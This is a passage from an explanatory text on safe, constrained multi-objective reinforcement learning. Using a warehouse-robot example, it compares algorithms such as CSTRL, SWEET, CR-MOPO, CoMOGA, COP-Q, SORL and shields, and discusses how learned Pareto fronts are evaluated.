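The table shows how the robot would treat a candidate that sends it to the dock as often as step 4 allows and to the corridor otherwise. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the robot already knows the corridor is harmless.

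| Plausible damage rates at the dock | Dock's share in the candidate | Chance of using the baseline | Dock's share of all runs | True damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 0.015 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.0375 |
| 0.30 exactly | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 0.05 |

At first the robot visits the dock on only 5% of its runs. As its estimate improves, that share rises towards one in six, which is the share at the corner of the safe front.

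CSTRL also has to learn the targets $V_i^{*}$. For each objective, it trains an extra policy that maximises that objective alone, with the same projection and coin toss. One round therefore takes $m+1$ runs, or three for the robot. Optimistic linear support and IPRO also train a policy for each objective alone, but they don't limit damage.

After $T$ rounds, CSTRL averages the occupancy measures of its main policies and returns the policy whose occupancy measure equals that average. An average of safe occupancy measures is also safe, because its cost is the average of their costs. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent executes and the policy it returns have zero violation.

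### Exploring before the preference is known

CSTRL has to explore again for each new preference, while the second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores only once. PF-CSTRL replaces the weighted rewards in step 3 with an artificial reward for uncertainty. This reward is the larger of two bonuses, one for uncertainty about an action's rewards and one for uncertainty about its next state. PF-CSTRL keeps the projection and the coin toss, and needs only one run per round.

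As with PF-UCB, the agent collects no more data once the operator names a preference. It then repeats the planning steps $K$ times. Li and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee for the exploration runs, the policies generated during planning and the final policy.

Because PF-UCB tries the robot's three routes equally often, its damage rate would be 0.35/3, or about 0.12, more than twice the limit.

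Data from safe policies can be enough to compute the safe front, because the agent needs to know only about the places that safe policies visit and the cost of those visits. With high probability, every safe policy passes step 4, so the candidate can go wherever a safe policy could. The coin also leads the agent to follow the candidate on at least a fraction $(\tau-\gamma)/d$ of its runs, because the highest plausible cost is at most $d$, the number of steps that the constraint covers. For the robot, this minimum is 5%.

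### A thin margin slows learning

Li and colleagues bound how far each algorithm's final policy falls short of the best safe policy under the smooth Tchebycheff rule. Without constants, logarithms and terms that shrink faster, the bounds are

$$\text{CSTRL:}\quad (1+\phi H)\,H^2S^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}$$

$$\text{PF-CSTRL:}\quad \phi\,H^4S^2\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}+\frac{H}{\sqrt{K}}$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run. The factor for safety is

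$$\phi=\max_j\frac{d^2}{(\tau_j-\gamma_j)^2}$$

In this formula, $d$ equals 1 if each constraint applies to a single step and $H$ if each applies to the whole run. It is not the number of objectives, which appears only in the logarithms, apart from the extra runs that CSTRL makes in each round.

The robot makes one decision per run, so φ is $1/0.05^2=400$. If the warehouse lowered the limit to 0.025, the margin would halve and φ would rise to 1,600. Since the main error term is proportional to $\phi/\sqrt{T}$, reaching the same accuracy would then take about 16 times as many rounds.

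The bound for PF-CSTRL is about $H\sqrt{S}$ times the one for CSTRL, which corresponds to about $H^2S$ times as many rounds. In the larger warehouse, with 100 states and 20 steps per run, this is about 40,000 times as many. With three objectives, CSTRL makes four runs per round and PF-CSTRL makes one, so PF-CSTRL needs about 10,000 times as many runs. If the bounds were exact, exploring once would save runs only for an operator who wanted policies for more than about 10,000 preferences.

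They are upper bounds, though, and there are signs that they are loose. The margin first appears in the proof for CSTRL as $1/(\tau-\gamma)$, which Li and colleagues then replace with the larger quantity φ. If they kept the original term, halving the margin would require only 4 times as many rounds. A bound that Huang and colleagues cite for OptPess-LP, a single-objective method from 2021, also grows only with the inverse of the margin.

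The absolute numbers are useless for planning. For the larger warehouse with 4 actions, a limit on a single step and a margin of 0.05, CSTRL's formula gives about $4\times10^{19}$ rounds for an error of 1 on a scale up to 20. Each round also requires a large calculation, because CSTRL has to project several occupancy measures, each with 800,000 entries for this warehouse.

Li and colleagues report no experiments, and the ten appendices to their paper contain only proofs and supporting lemmas. The paper therefore doesn't show how many runs either algorithm would need in practice, or how often it would fall back on the baseline.

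### When nobody has measured the baseline

The coin toss requires a value for the baseline's cost γ. If the operator trusts the baseline but has never measured its cost, the agent can start by running it and recording the costs. It stops when the average cost is below the limit by three times the margin of error. It then uses a cautious estimate of γ, which with high probability is at most halfway from the true value to the limit. The safety margin therefore shrinks by at most half, and φ grows by at most a factor of 4. Every policy the agent runs is still safe, because it runs only the baseline while measuring.

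With a million rounds in total and a 5% chance of failure, the rule requires the robot to make about 33,000 trips through the corridor before it explores. The trips are harmless but slow. A wider margin would shorten this phase, since the number of trips is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

If no baseline is available, Li and colleagues have the agent find one by combining two learning procedures. One looks for policies with a low weighted cost, and the other keeps raising the weight on the constraints that those policies break most. The agent stops when its total recorded costs are far enough below their limits. Its new baseline is a random choice among all the policies it tried. Some of these may have been unsafe, but their average is safe with high probability.

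This first phase has no guarantee of zero violation. The total violation is at most $d$ times the number of rounds in the phase. Li and colleagues call this constant because it doesn't keep growing with the total number of rounds $T$. A constant can still be very large. The number of rounds that their proof needs is of order

$$\frac{H^4S^2A+nd^2}{\varrho^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of constraints and $\varrho$ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. With a margin of 0.05, this is about 2.6 trillion rounds for the larger warehouse. Even if the true number were a million times smaller, it would be cheaper to have an engineer write a slow, careful controller.

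### Whether safe exploration needs more runs

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper seems to contradict the large safety factors above. They study reward-free exploration with a limit on expected cost. The agent knows the cost of each action in each state but not where its actions lead. Their method, SWEET, works as follows:

1. The agent runs the baseline and estimates where each action leads.
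2. For any policy, it calculates an *uncertainty*, the largest error that its estimates could cause in the policy's expected reward or cost.
3. While the baseline's estimated cost plus its uncertainty is too close to the limit, the agent keeps running the baseline.
4. After that, it allows every policy whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the limit. It runs the most uncertain of these and updates its estimates.
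5. It stops when even the most uncertain allowed policy is below a chosen threshold.

The operator then gives the agent a reward function, and possibly a new cost and a new limit. The agent computes a policy from its estimates without further exploration.

If the limit changes, the agent may need to know about policies it was never allowed to run. The proof covers these by mixing an unsafe policy with the baseline, using the unsafe policy in a fraction $x$ of runs that is small enough for the mixture to be allowed. Huang and colleagues define uncertainty so that a mixture is at least as uncertain as the weighted average of its parts. So if the mixture's uncertainty is below the threshold $b$, the unsafe policy's uncertainty is at most $b/x$. For the dock, $x$ is about 1/6, so occasional trips are enough to estimate its value, with at most six times the error. If a new owner later raised the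 limit, the agent could already compute policies that use the dock more often.

With returns and costs scaled so that a run's total is at most 1, the number of runs for the tabular version of SWEET is of the following order:

| Where a safety limit applies | Order of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| During exploration only | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ |
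| During exploration and in the final policy | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^2}+\dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ |

Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve, κ is the baseline's known margin, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap for any limit the operator might set. The first row matches the best earlier result for exploration without a limit. In the other two rows, the number of runs grows the same way with the number of states and actions and with the accuracy, and in this sense safety adds "nearly no" sample complexity.

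The claim depends on treating the gap, Δ, as a constant. If the limit is half of the largest possible cost and some policy has zero cost, Δ is 0.5 and safe exploration multiplies the main term by 4. The robot's gap is 0.05, so its multiplier is 400, or 160,000 if the final policy must obey the same limit.

Li and colleagues' result for exploration before the preference is known has the same dependence. Their error bound is proportional to φ, so the number of rounds grows with $\phi^2$, which is also 160,000 for the robot. In both papers, halving the margin requires about 16 times as many runs when the limit applies throughout, though Huang and colleagues leave the margin out of their headline result.

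The papers differ much more in the remaining factors. For a limit on the whole run and the same relative accuracy, PF-CSTRL's bound is about $H^5S^2$ times SWEET's, or 32 billion times in the larger warehouse. PF-CSTRL's task is harder in one respect, because it must estimate the rewards and costs from noisy observations. But SWEET prepares for every reward function, including every linear mixture of speed, energy saving and quietness. This noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so better proofs could probably lower PF-CSTRL's bound a great deal.

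A designer who already knows the reward and cost of each action would therefore do better to start from SWEET. Huang and colleagues also have a version for environments with too many states to count separately, if a few hidden features determine the transitions. This version sometimes acts at random to cover more of the environment, so it lowers its safety limit in advance by the most that those random actions could add to the cost.

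### What zero violation permits

The word "safe" in these guarantees refers to an average over runs. A robot that always takes the main aisle damages something on one run in 20, and its constraint violation is zero. A robot that picks its route at random and takes the dock on one run in six also has zero violation, because its chance of damage averaged over both routes is within the limit. On runs through the dock, however, the chance of damage is 0.30, and people who work there bear all of that risk. Limits on single steps have the same weakness, because they also apply to the expected cost.

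The limit also restricts damage per run but not total damage. The robot needs 6,400 visits to measure the dock as precisely as the ordinary front requires. If it visits in at most one of every six runs, those visits take at least 38,400 runs and still cause about 1,920 incidents, spread over a longer period.

Learning the safe front requires a less precise estimate of the dock's score. No safe policy uses the dock on more than a sixth of its runs, so an error of 0.6 in the dock's score changes a safe policy's score by at most 0.1. By the earlier rule, 178 visits are enough to detect a gap of 0.6, and they cause about 53 incidents.

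It is harder to establish that the aisle is safe, because its damage rate is exactly at the limit of 0.05. After 6,400 tries, the highest plausible rate (two standard errors above the average) is about 0.055. To stay within the limit even at that rate, the robot could use the aisle on only 90% of its runs and would have to take the corridor on the rest, which would lower its speed from 5 to 4.7. Getting within 0.1 of the full speed would take about 64,000 tries of the aisle, with about 3,200 incidents. That is more damage than learning the ordinary front would cause, yet none of it counts as a violation. A designer can avoid most of this damage by accepting the slightly slower policy.

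She can't avoid it by setting the limit to zero, because the guarantees hold only if the baseline's damage rate is strictly below the limit, and no damage rate is below zero. She could set the limit to 0.001, but the robot might then explore on as few as one run in 1,000, and φ would be a million.

The guarantee also has a chance δ of failing, and it does not bound how bad a failure would be. Reducing δ requires fairly little extra data because δ appears only inside logarithms. Errors in the cost signal are more serious, since no choice of δ accounts for them. Suppose the robot's sensors miss a third of all incidents. The recorded damage rate at the dock is then 0.20, and the robot calculates that it can go there on a quarter of its runs. The robot's true overall damage rate is 0.075, which is 50% above the limit, but its records show no violation.

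A baseline can go out of date in a similar way. If the corridor gets busier and its damage rate rises from zero to 0.02, the mixture of five corridor runs to one dock run has a damage rate of about 0.067. An agent that still uses the old corridor rate would fall back on the baseline too rarely, and the baseline would be less safe than the agent assumed.

Finally, Li and colleagues' two algorithms and the tabular version of SWEET count visits to each state separately. A robot that navigates by camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. If it treated every image as a new state, its margins of error would never shrink, and it would keep following the baseline on about 95% of its runs, however long it trained.

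## Applying safety constraints to neural-network policies

A robot that navigates by camera needs a policy that treats similar images alike. Designers usually use a neural network, whose parameters (adjustable numbers) determine the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the parameters in small steps that should improve the returns. The guarantees based on visit counts no longer apply. Instead, additional networks called *critics* estimate the policy's expected return on each objective and its expected cost under each constraint. If a critic underestimates a cost, the agent can exceed the limit while its own estimates show no violation.

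### Charging for damage

The standard way to enforce a limit on cost is the *Lagrangian method*, which multiplies the cost by a penalty weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the warehouse robot gives speed and energy saving equal weight. The wall corridor and the main aisle then score 5.5 each, and the loading dock scores 8. After the charge, the scores are:

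- Corridor: $5.5$
- Aisle: $5.5-0.05\lambda$
- Dock: $8-0.30\lambda$

The robot prefers the dock route until λ exceeds 8.33. If λ starts at zero and changes after each run by the route's damage rate minus the limit of 0.05, each dock run adds 0.25 to λ. The robot therefore makes 34 dock runs, with about 10 incidents, before it changes route. If the adjustments are a tenth of that size, it makes 334 dock runs, with about 100 incidents.

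Each corridor run then lowers λ by 0.05, and the robot soon tries the dock again. In the long run it takes the dock on one run in six, so its average damage rate equals the limit. But at any moment its policy is either "always corridor" or "always dock". If a designer stops training while it is "always dock", the resulting policy has a damage rate of 0.30.

Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022), in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, generalise the Lagrangian method. Their framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), treats the rewards and costs as separate objectives and learns which preference over them produces a policy that meets the limits. One version learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, for designers who don't yet know the exact limit. Like the Lagrangian method, LP3 adjusts its weights in response to violations,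 so it can't prevent the first ones.

### Switching between rewards and costs

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Balanced*, do without a multiplier. Their method, constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimisation (CR-MOPO), repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the current policy's return on every objective and its cost under every constraint.
2. If every estimated cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, it adds the policy to a list of candidates and takes a step that improves the rewards.
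3. Otherwise, it picks one of the broken constraints and takes a step that reduces that cost, ignoring the rewards.

When training ends, it returns one policy picked at random from the list.

The update that improves the rewards must account for conflicts between objectives. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are $\mathbf{g}_1=(3,0)$ for speed and $\mathbf{g}_2=(-1,1)$ for energy saving. Their equally weighted average is $(1, 0.5)$. Moving in that direction improves speed at a rate of 3 but worsens energy saving at a rate of 0.5, because the larger gradient dominates the average.

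CR-MOPO instead looks for the step $\mathbf{x}$ that does most for the objective that gains least:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\ \min_i\left\{w_i\,\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}-\frac{\psi_1}{2}\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}F\,\mathbf{x}-\frac{\psi_2}{2}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{v}\|^2\right\}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on objective $i$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the weighted average of the gradients. The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, so the second term discourages abrupt changes in behaviour. The third term keeps the step close to $\mathbf{v}$.

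If $F$ is the identity matrix and both ψ's are 1, the solution in the example is (0.25, 0.5), which improves speed at a rate of 0.75 and energy saving at a rate of 0.25. CR-MOPO reduces conflicts but does not rule them out, because if the designer raises $\psi_2$ above 2, the solution moves so close to the weighted average that energy saving gets worse again.

CR-MOPO calculates each gradient's weight from the same noisy data as the gradient itself, which biases the combined step. Gu and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging the weights over successive updates.

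*Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on the worst-off objective, but applies the idea to the returns to promote fairness between objectives under explicit constraints.

For finite environments, Gu and colleagues prove that the returned policy exceeds the cost limits by at most the tolerance, averaged over the random choice from the list. The tolerance shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The proof does not cover the policies the agent runs during training, and in the experiments CR-MOPO did not enforce the cost limits for the first 40 epochs (5 in one humanoid task).

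After that, its safety depends on how well it measures the cost. Suppose the robot accepts a policy if its damage rate over 20 runs is within the limit of 0.05, which allows at most one incident. A policy with a true damage rate of 0.10 would pass 39% of the time. With 200 runs, it would pass about 1% of the time. If the recorded damage rate of accepted policies stays above the estimates, the designer should suspect this problem.

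Gu and colleagues tested CR-MOPO on simulated robots, including a running cheetah, a hopper, a swimmer and a humanoid. On the cheetah, they compared it with CRPO, which switches between reward and cost in the same way but blends the rewards into one. CR-MOPO learned faster and achieved a better balance of reward and safety. They also compared it with LP3 on two robots, with a cost limit of 1.5:

| Robot | Reward | CR-MOPO | LP3 |
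|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Moving | Over 800 | Over 250 |
| Walker | Height | Over 600 | About 800 |
| Humanoid | Moving left | At least 400 | About 400 |
| Humanoid | Moving forward | About 600 | About 300 |

Gu and colleagues call their results significantly better, which is fair for the humanoid. On the walker, however, LP3 received more reward for height, so neither policy dominates the other. Gu and colleagues also suggest that CR-MOPO may score higher because it pushes policies up to the cost limit. A policy at the limit has no room for errors in the cost estimate. For tightly constrained tasks, they offer a softer version that also treats the cost as an objective, to keep the policy further inside the safe region.

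### Covering a range of preferences

CR-MOPO returns one policy for one set of weights. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the safe Pareto front. Their method, CoMOGA, turns the objectives into constraints too. For a given preference $\mathbf{w}$, it looks for the smallest step that satisfies

$$\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}\ \geq\ w_i e_i\ \text{ for every objective},\qquad C_k+\mathbf{b}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}\ \leq\ \tau_k\ \text{ for every constraint}$$

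where $e_i$ is the largest improvement in objective $i$ that a step of the permitted length could bring. $C_k$ is the current cost, $\mathbf{b}_k$ is its gradient and $\tau_k$ is its limit. C-MORL, the method of Liu and colleagues, also constrains the objectives, but only to guide its search along the front.

In the example with two parameters, suppose a step can be at most 0.1 long. The largest possible improvements are then 0.30 for speed and 0.14 for energy saving, and equal weights require half of each. The smallest step that achieves both is (0.05, 0.121). This is longer than 0.1, so CoMOGA shrinks it to (0.038, 0.092), which still improves speed by 0.115 and energy saving by 0.054. If the current policy already exceeds a cost limit, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and takes the smallest step that should bring the cost back within the limit.

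To cover many preferences, CoMOGA draws several at random (ten per update in the experiments) and calculates a separate step for each. It then trains one preference-conditioned network to imitate all the resulting policies.

Kim and colleagues compared CoMOGA with LP3 and with three multi-objective methods that they adapted to constraints by adding a Lagrangian penalty. In the locomotion tests, two- and four-legged robots had to follow speed commands and save energy while keeping their balance, height and footstep timing within limits. In four navigation tasks, one or two robots had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas.

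CoMOGA met every limit and had the highest hypervolume in all six tasks, although one rival nearly matched its hypervolume in one of them. LP3 performed about as well on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one, and broke a limit in at least one navigation task. When Kim and colleagues replaced CoMOGA's treatment of the constraints with a Lagrangian penalty, the constrained quantities became unstable. When they replaced its treatment of the objectives with a weighted sum, it still met the limits but had a lower hypervolume.

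The policies were evaluated once every 100,000 steps, so the results don't show how many violations occurred in between. Since CoMOGA corrects a policy only after estimating that it has broken a limit, some violations during training are to be expected.

CoMOGA's rule against worsening any objective can also leave much of the front unlearned. Suppose the robot's only parameter is the share of runs on which it takes the dock instead of the corridor, and this share starts at one half. The damage rate is then 0.15, so CoMOGA lowers the share until the rate meets the limit, at one run in six. From there, fewer dock trips would reduce speed, and more would reduce energy saving and exceed the limit. The robot therefore stays at (3.17, 8.67) whatever preference the operator enters. If the share had started at one run in ten, it would have stayed at one in ten.

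Both are valid points on the safe Pareto front, and Kim and colleagues prove only that CoMOGA converges to one such point in a finite environment. A large network that starts far from the front can reach different points under different preferences, but they acknowledge that it may still cover only a narrow part of the front. Their measure of how evenly the policies are spread can't detect this narrowness, because it divides the gaps between policies by the width of the front that the method found. A designer can check for it by entering extreme preferences and seeing whether the returns change.

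### Cautious estimates without excess caution

Critics tend to overestimate returns because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate often picks one whose estimate is too high. A common remedy is to train several critics and use their average minus a penalty that grows with their disagreement. With two objectives, such as reward and safety, most methods lower each estimate separately. If the errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated, critics that overestimate safety tend to underestimate reward, so both averages are unlikely to be much too high. Applying the full penalty to both is then needlessly cautious.

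Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, use this correlation. For tasks in which an accident ends the run, their method treats safety as a reward for surviving. With equal weights, the cautious estimates are

$$Q_s'=\mu_s-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma_s$$

$$Q_r'=\mu_r-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma_r\left(\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)$$

where $s$ stands for safety and $r$ for reward, μ is the critics' average, σ is the standard deviation of their estimates, ρ is the correlation between the two objectives and β sets the overall caution. The safety estimate doesn't depend on ρ, which is how COP-Q gives safety priority.

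Suppose both standard deviations are 2 and β is 1. With no correlation, COP-Q lowers both estimates by 1.41. At a correlation of −0.41, it still lowers the safety estimate by 1.41 but lowers the reward estimate by only 0.71. If the correlation falls below about −0.71, COP-Q raises the reward estimate above the critics' average.

Li and colleagues compared COP-Q with three methods that combine critics without accounting for the correlation. The table gives the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes after training, with the standard deviation over ten training runs.

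| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate for each objective, shared critics | 19 ± 14 | 88 ± 31 | 21 ± 12 | 970 ± 11 |
| Lower estimate for each objective, separate critics | 16 ± 9 | 19 ± 10 | 22 ± 7 | 912 ± 83 |
| Lower estimate of the total | 253 ± 227 | 62 ± 19 | 31 ± 16 | 968 ± 25 |
| COP-Q | 7 ± 6 | 13 ± 6 | 23 ± 13 | 31 ± 22 |

Most of COP-Q's advantage comes from the humanoid, which also had the most negative correlation (−0.41). With the other methods, the humanoid fell in more than 90% of episodes, so their policies had probably not learned to walk within the training budget.

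The result also depends on Li and colleagues' safety signal, which included forward speed as well as staying upright. When they used staying upright alone, COP-Q was no safer than the method with separate critics, and its training was unstable on the hopper and humanoid. Falls are rare and the signal is either 0 or 1, so the critics' predictions hardly differ and the estimated correlation becomes unreliable. The warehouse robot's damage signal is also binary and rarely triggered.

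Li and colleagues also tested COP-Q with a Lagrangian penalty on tasks with a cost limit. In the hardest navigation tasks, with a limit of 10 per episode, two methods that make a separate, cautious estimate of the cost ended with almost no cost but much lower returns than COP-Q, whose costs settled near or below the limit.

The correlation explanation fits these tasks less well. Replacing the survival reward with a cost changes the signs in the formula, so a negative correlation between cost and reward makes the reward estimate more cautious. It is unclear whether Li and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost before measuring the negative correlations they report. COP-Q also raises the cost estimate by $\beta\sigma_c\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the critics' cost estimates and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. This increase is zero when $\lambda$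 is zero, so it gives no protection to an agent that starts without a penalty.

The low returns of the cautious methods show how overcaution can hide part of the front. If a critic estimates the dock's damage rate at 0.60 instead of 0.30, the robot can use the dock on only one run in twelve. The fastest mixture of corridor and dock then has a speed of 2.58 instead of 3.17. Because the robot visits the dock less often, it also collects less of the data that would correct the estimate. A sign of overcaution is a cost far below the limit even when the operator strongly prefers speed. COP-Q returns only one policy, so it must be combined with another method to map the front.

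### Reshaping the reward

A *safety critic* estimates how likely the policy is to cause a failure later in the run, counting distant failures less. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use this estimate, $q$, to change the reward $r$ itself. Their method, SORL, gives the agent

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}(1-kq)\,r & \text{if } r\geq 0\\ kq\,r & \text{if } r<0\\ -C & \text{if the action leads to a failure}\end{cases}$$

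where $k$ sets how much the safety critic counts and $C$ is a large penalty. If $q$ is 0.30 and $k$ is 1, a harmless dock run that would have scored 8 now scores 5.6. SORL trains two safety critics and uses the higher estimate.

Under the formula's second line, an action that the critic rates as perfectly safe gets a reward of zero whether its original reward was −1 or −10, so the agent can't distinguish a safe action with a small penalty from one with a large penalty. A designer who penalizes energy use should check for this effect before using the formula.

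Honari and colleagues prove that, with suitable values of $k$ and $C$, the best policy for the reshaped reward chooses safe actions over unsafe ones. The proof assumes that whether a state counts as a failure is deterministic, and that once failure is inevitable, it happens within a fixed number of steps. The proof covers only the policy at the end of training. During training, the safety critic has to learn from failures, and it had no pretraining in the experiments.

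Honari and colleagues measured harm during training as the share of episodes that ended in a failure. They used seven simulated tasks, such as running below a speed limit, flying a drone in a restricted area and turning an egg in a robot hand without crushing it. SORL beat six other safe-learning methods on both return and failure rate in two tasks. In three others, it had a much lower failure rate and comparable returns. In the remaining two, it had higher returns and nearly the lowest failure rate.

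The best setting varied between robots. A more aggressive setting helped the walker reach higher returns with fewer violations, while the ant needed a more conservative one. A designer may therefore need several training attempts, each with its own failures, to find a good setting. Although its title includes "multi-objective", SORL combines reward and safety into a single number and returns one policy.

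### Blocking an action before it happens

All the methods so far change the policy after it has done something wrong. A *shield* instead checks each action the policy proposes before the agent takes it. If the shield predicts that the action is unsafe, it blocks it or substitutes another.

Honari and colleagues describe several ways to apply safety constraints to neural-network policies. One rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Another directly calculates a correction to the proposed action, and a third trains a separate policy to edit unsafe actions. Recovery RL hands control to a backup policy or a planner when the agent gets into danger.

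A shield can work with any learner, so the learner determines whether the result is one policy or a front. The shield can enforce limits from the first run if its predictions are right from the start. A shield that has to learn what is dangerous has the same early failures as a safety critic.

The learner also has to record the action the agent actually took. Suppose the robot proposes the dock, but the shield sends it through the corridor. If the robot records the result under "dock", it will learn that the dock earns (2, 9), and the estimated front will be wrong even though every run was safe.

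A shield can also be stricter than a limit on the average damage rate. If it blocks every action with a damage rate above 0.05, the robot can never use the dock, and only mixtures of the corridor and the aisle remain. At a speed of 3.17, the best remaining policy has an energy saving of 7.83 instead of 8.67, but its damage rate is about 0.02 instead of 0.05, and nobody at the dock faces a 30% chance of damage per run.

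Shields fail when their model of the environment is wrong. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a shelf and the shield assumes the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The shield allows speeds up to 2 metres per second, from which the robot would stop just in time. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, it hits the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second. The shield will have logged every action as approved. If the model underestimates the brakes, the shield will block many harmless actions, and the policies that need those actions will be missing from the front. A designer can look for both errors by comparing predicted and actual stopping distances, starting at low speed.

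### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it returns | Limits during training | Limits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP3 | One policy, or a set in one version | Reacts to violations | Broken in at least one of Kim and colleagues' tests |
| CR-MOPO | One policy | Ignored at first, then restored after an estimated violation | Met on average within a tolerance, proved for finite environments |
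| CoMOGA | A front, in one network | Restored after an estimated violation | Met in all six constrained tasks |
| COP-Q | One policy | No guarantee | Costs near or below the limit |
| SORL | One policy | Fewer failures than most rivals, but not zero | Proved under strong assumptions |
| Shield | Depends on the learner | Enforced if the model is right | Enforced if the shield stays on and its model is right |

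CoMOGA is the natural starting point for an operator who wants the whole safe front. It had a higher hypervolume than LP3 in all six of Kim and colleagues' constrained tasks and, unlike LP3, met every limit. She should train it in a simulator, because it can still break its limits during training. If it has to learn on the real robot, she also needs a shield or a baseline policy that can take over.

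## Judging the front and what it cost to learn

Most comparisons so far have ranked learners by hypervolume, which doesn't account for damage done during training and can be misleading about the front itself.

### Three measures of a front

Hypervolume depends on a set of vector returns $\mathcal{F}$ and a reference point $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathrm{HV}(\mathcal{F};\mathbf{r})=\mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{V}\in\mathcal{F}}[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{V}]\Big)$$

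Here $[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{V}]$ is the box with $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ at opposite corners. From the reference point (0, 0), the warehouse robot's loading dock route scores 63 and the wall corridor route adds 4, for a total of 67.

A set of policies that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. *LEMUR* (2026) calls hypervolume the only common measure with this property. When neither set dominates the other, the reference point can decide the ranking. Measured from (0, 0), the even mixture of corridor and dock scores only 5.5 × 8 = 44 by itself. But *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 and places the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values. The corridor then becomes (0, 1), the dock (1, 0) and the mixture (0.5, 0.5). The mixture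 alone scores 0.36, more than the 0.21 for the two routes together, although no operator with linear weights would do better with the mixture than with the better of the two routes. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that hypervolume favours the middle of the front. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

*Expected utility*, the average score across operators with different preferences, has the formula

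$$\mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{V}\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}\Big]$$

If every speed weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected utility is 8.22 for the corridor and dock together and 5.5 for the corridor alone. This measure needs a distribution of preferences but no reference point. If the operator's weight is certain to be below 0.15, learning the dock adds nothing. Linear weights also give no credit for points in a dent in the front. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) cautions that differing reward scales can bias the result.

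The formula assumes that somebody always picks the best policy for each preference. A preference-conditioned network makes that choice itself and can choose wrongly. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore averages the scores of the policies that the network produces for each preference. Suppose a faulty network swaps the two routes, so that the robot takes the dock whenever the corridor is better and the corridor whenever the dock is better. The original formula still gives 8.22, but the operators would get 5.28 on average.

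If the true front $\mathcal{F}^*$ is known, a designer can measure the gap to it:

$$\varepsilon(\mathcal{F})=\max_{\mathbf{V}^*\in\mathcal{F}^*}\ \min_{\mathbf{V}\in\mathcal{F}}\ \max_i\,(V_i^*-V_i)$$

For each point on the true front, this measure finds the learned policy that falls short of it by the least, and the gap is the largest of these shortfalls. A robot that learned only the dock has a gap of 2, and one that learned only the corridor has a gap of 7. The gap is easy to interpret when the objectives have comparable units, but a single missed point can determine it. The larger problem is that the true front is rarely known outside small test problems. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023) provides MO-Gymnasium, a library of more than 20 environments that includes the true front where one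 is known.

### Fronts under a safety limit

A constrained learner that keeps the damage rate within 0.05 can return the three corner points of the safe front: (2, 9), (3.17, 8.67) and (5, 6). From (0, 0), their hypervolume is

$$2\times 9+1.17\times 8.67+1.83\times 6\approx 39.1$$

| Policies returned | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Gap to the corridor and dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor and dock | 67 | 8.22 | 0 |
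| Corners of the safe front | 39.1 | 6.33 | 4 |
| Corridor alone | 18 | 5.5 | 7 |

All three measures put the constrained learner far behind the unconstrained one because of the limit, even though it found every corner it was allowed to find. A fair comparison applies the same limit to both learners. The unconstrained learner then loses the dock and scores 18, or 28.1 if the operator builds the best permitted mixture of its two routes. Both scores are well below the constrained learner's 39.1.

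A designer can also divide each score by the highest score possible under the same rules, which is the hypervolume of the whole front with all mixtures included. That maximum is 74 for the ordinary front, and the unconstrained learner's two routes reach 91% of it. For the safe front the maximum is 41.8, and the constrained learner's three corners reach 94% of it.

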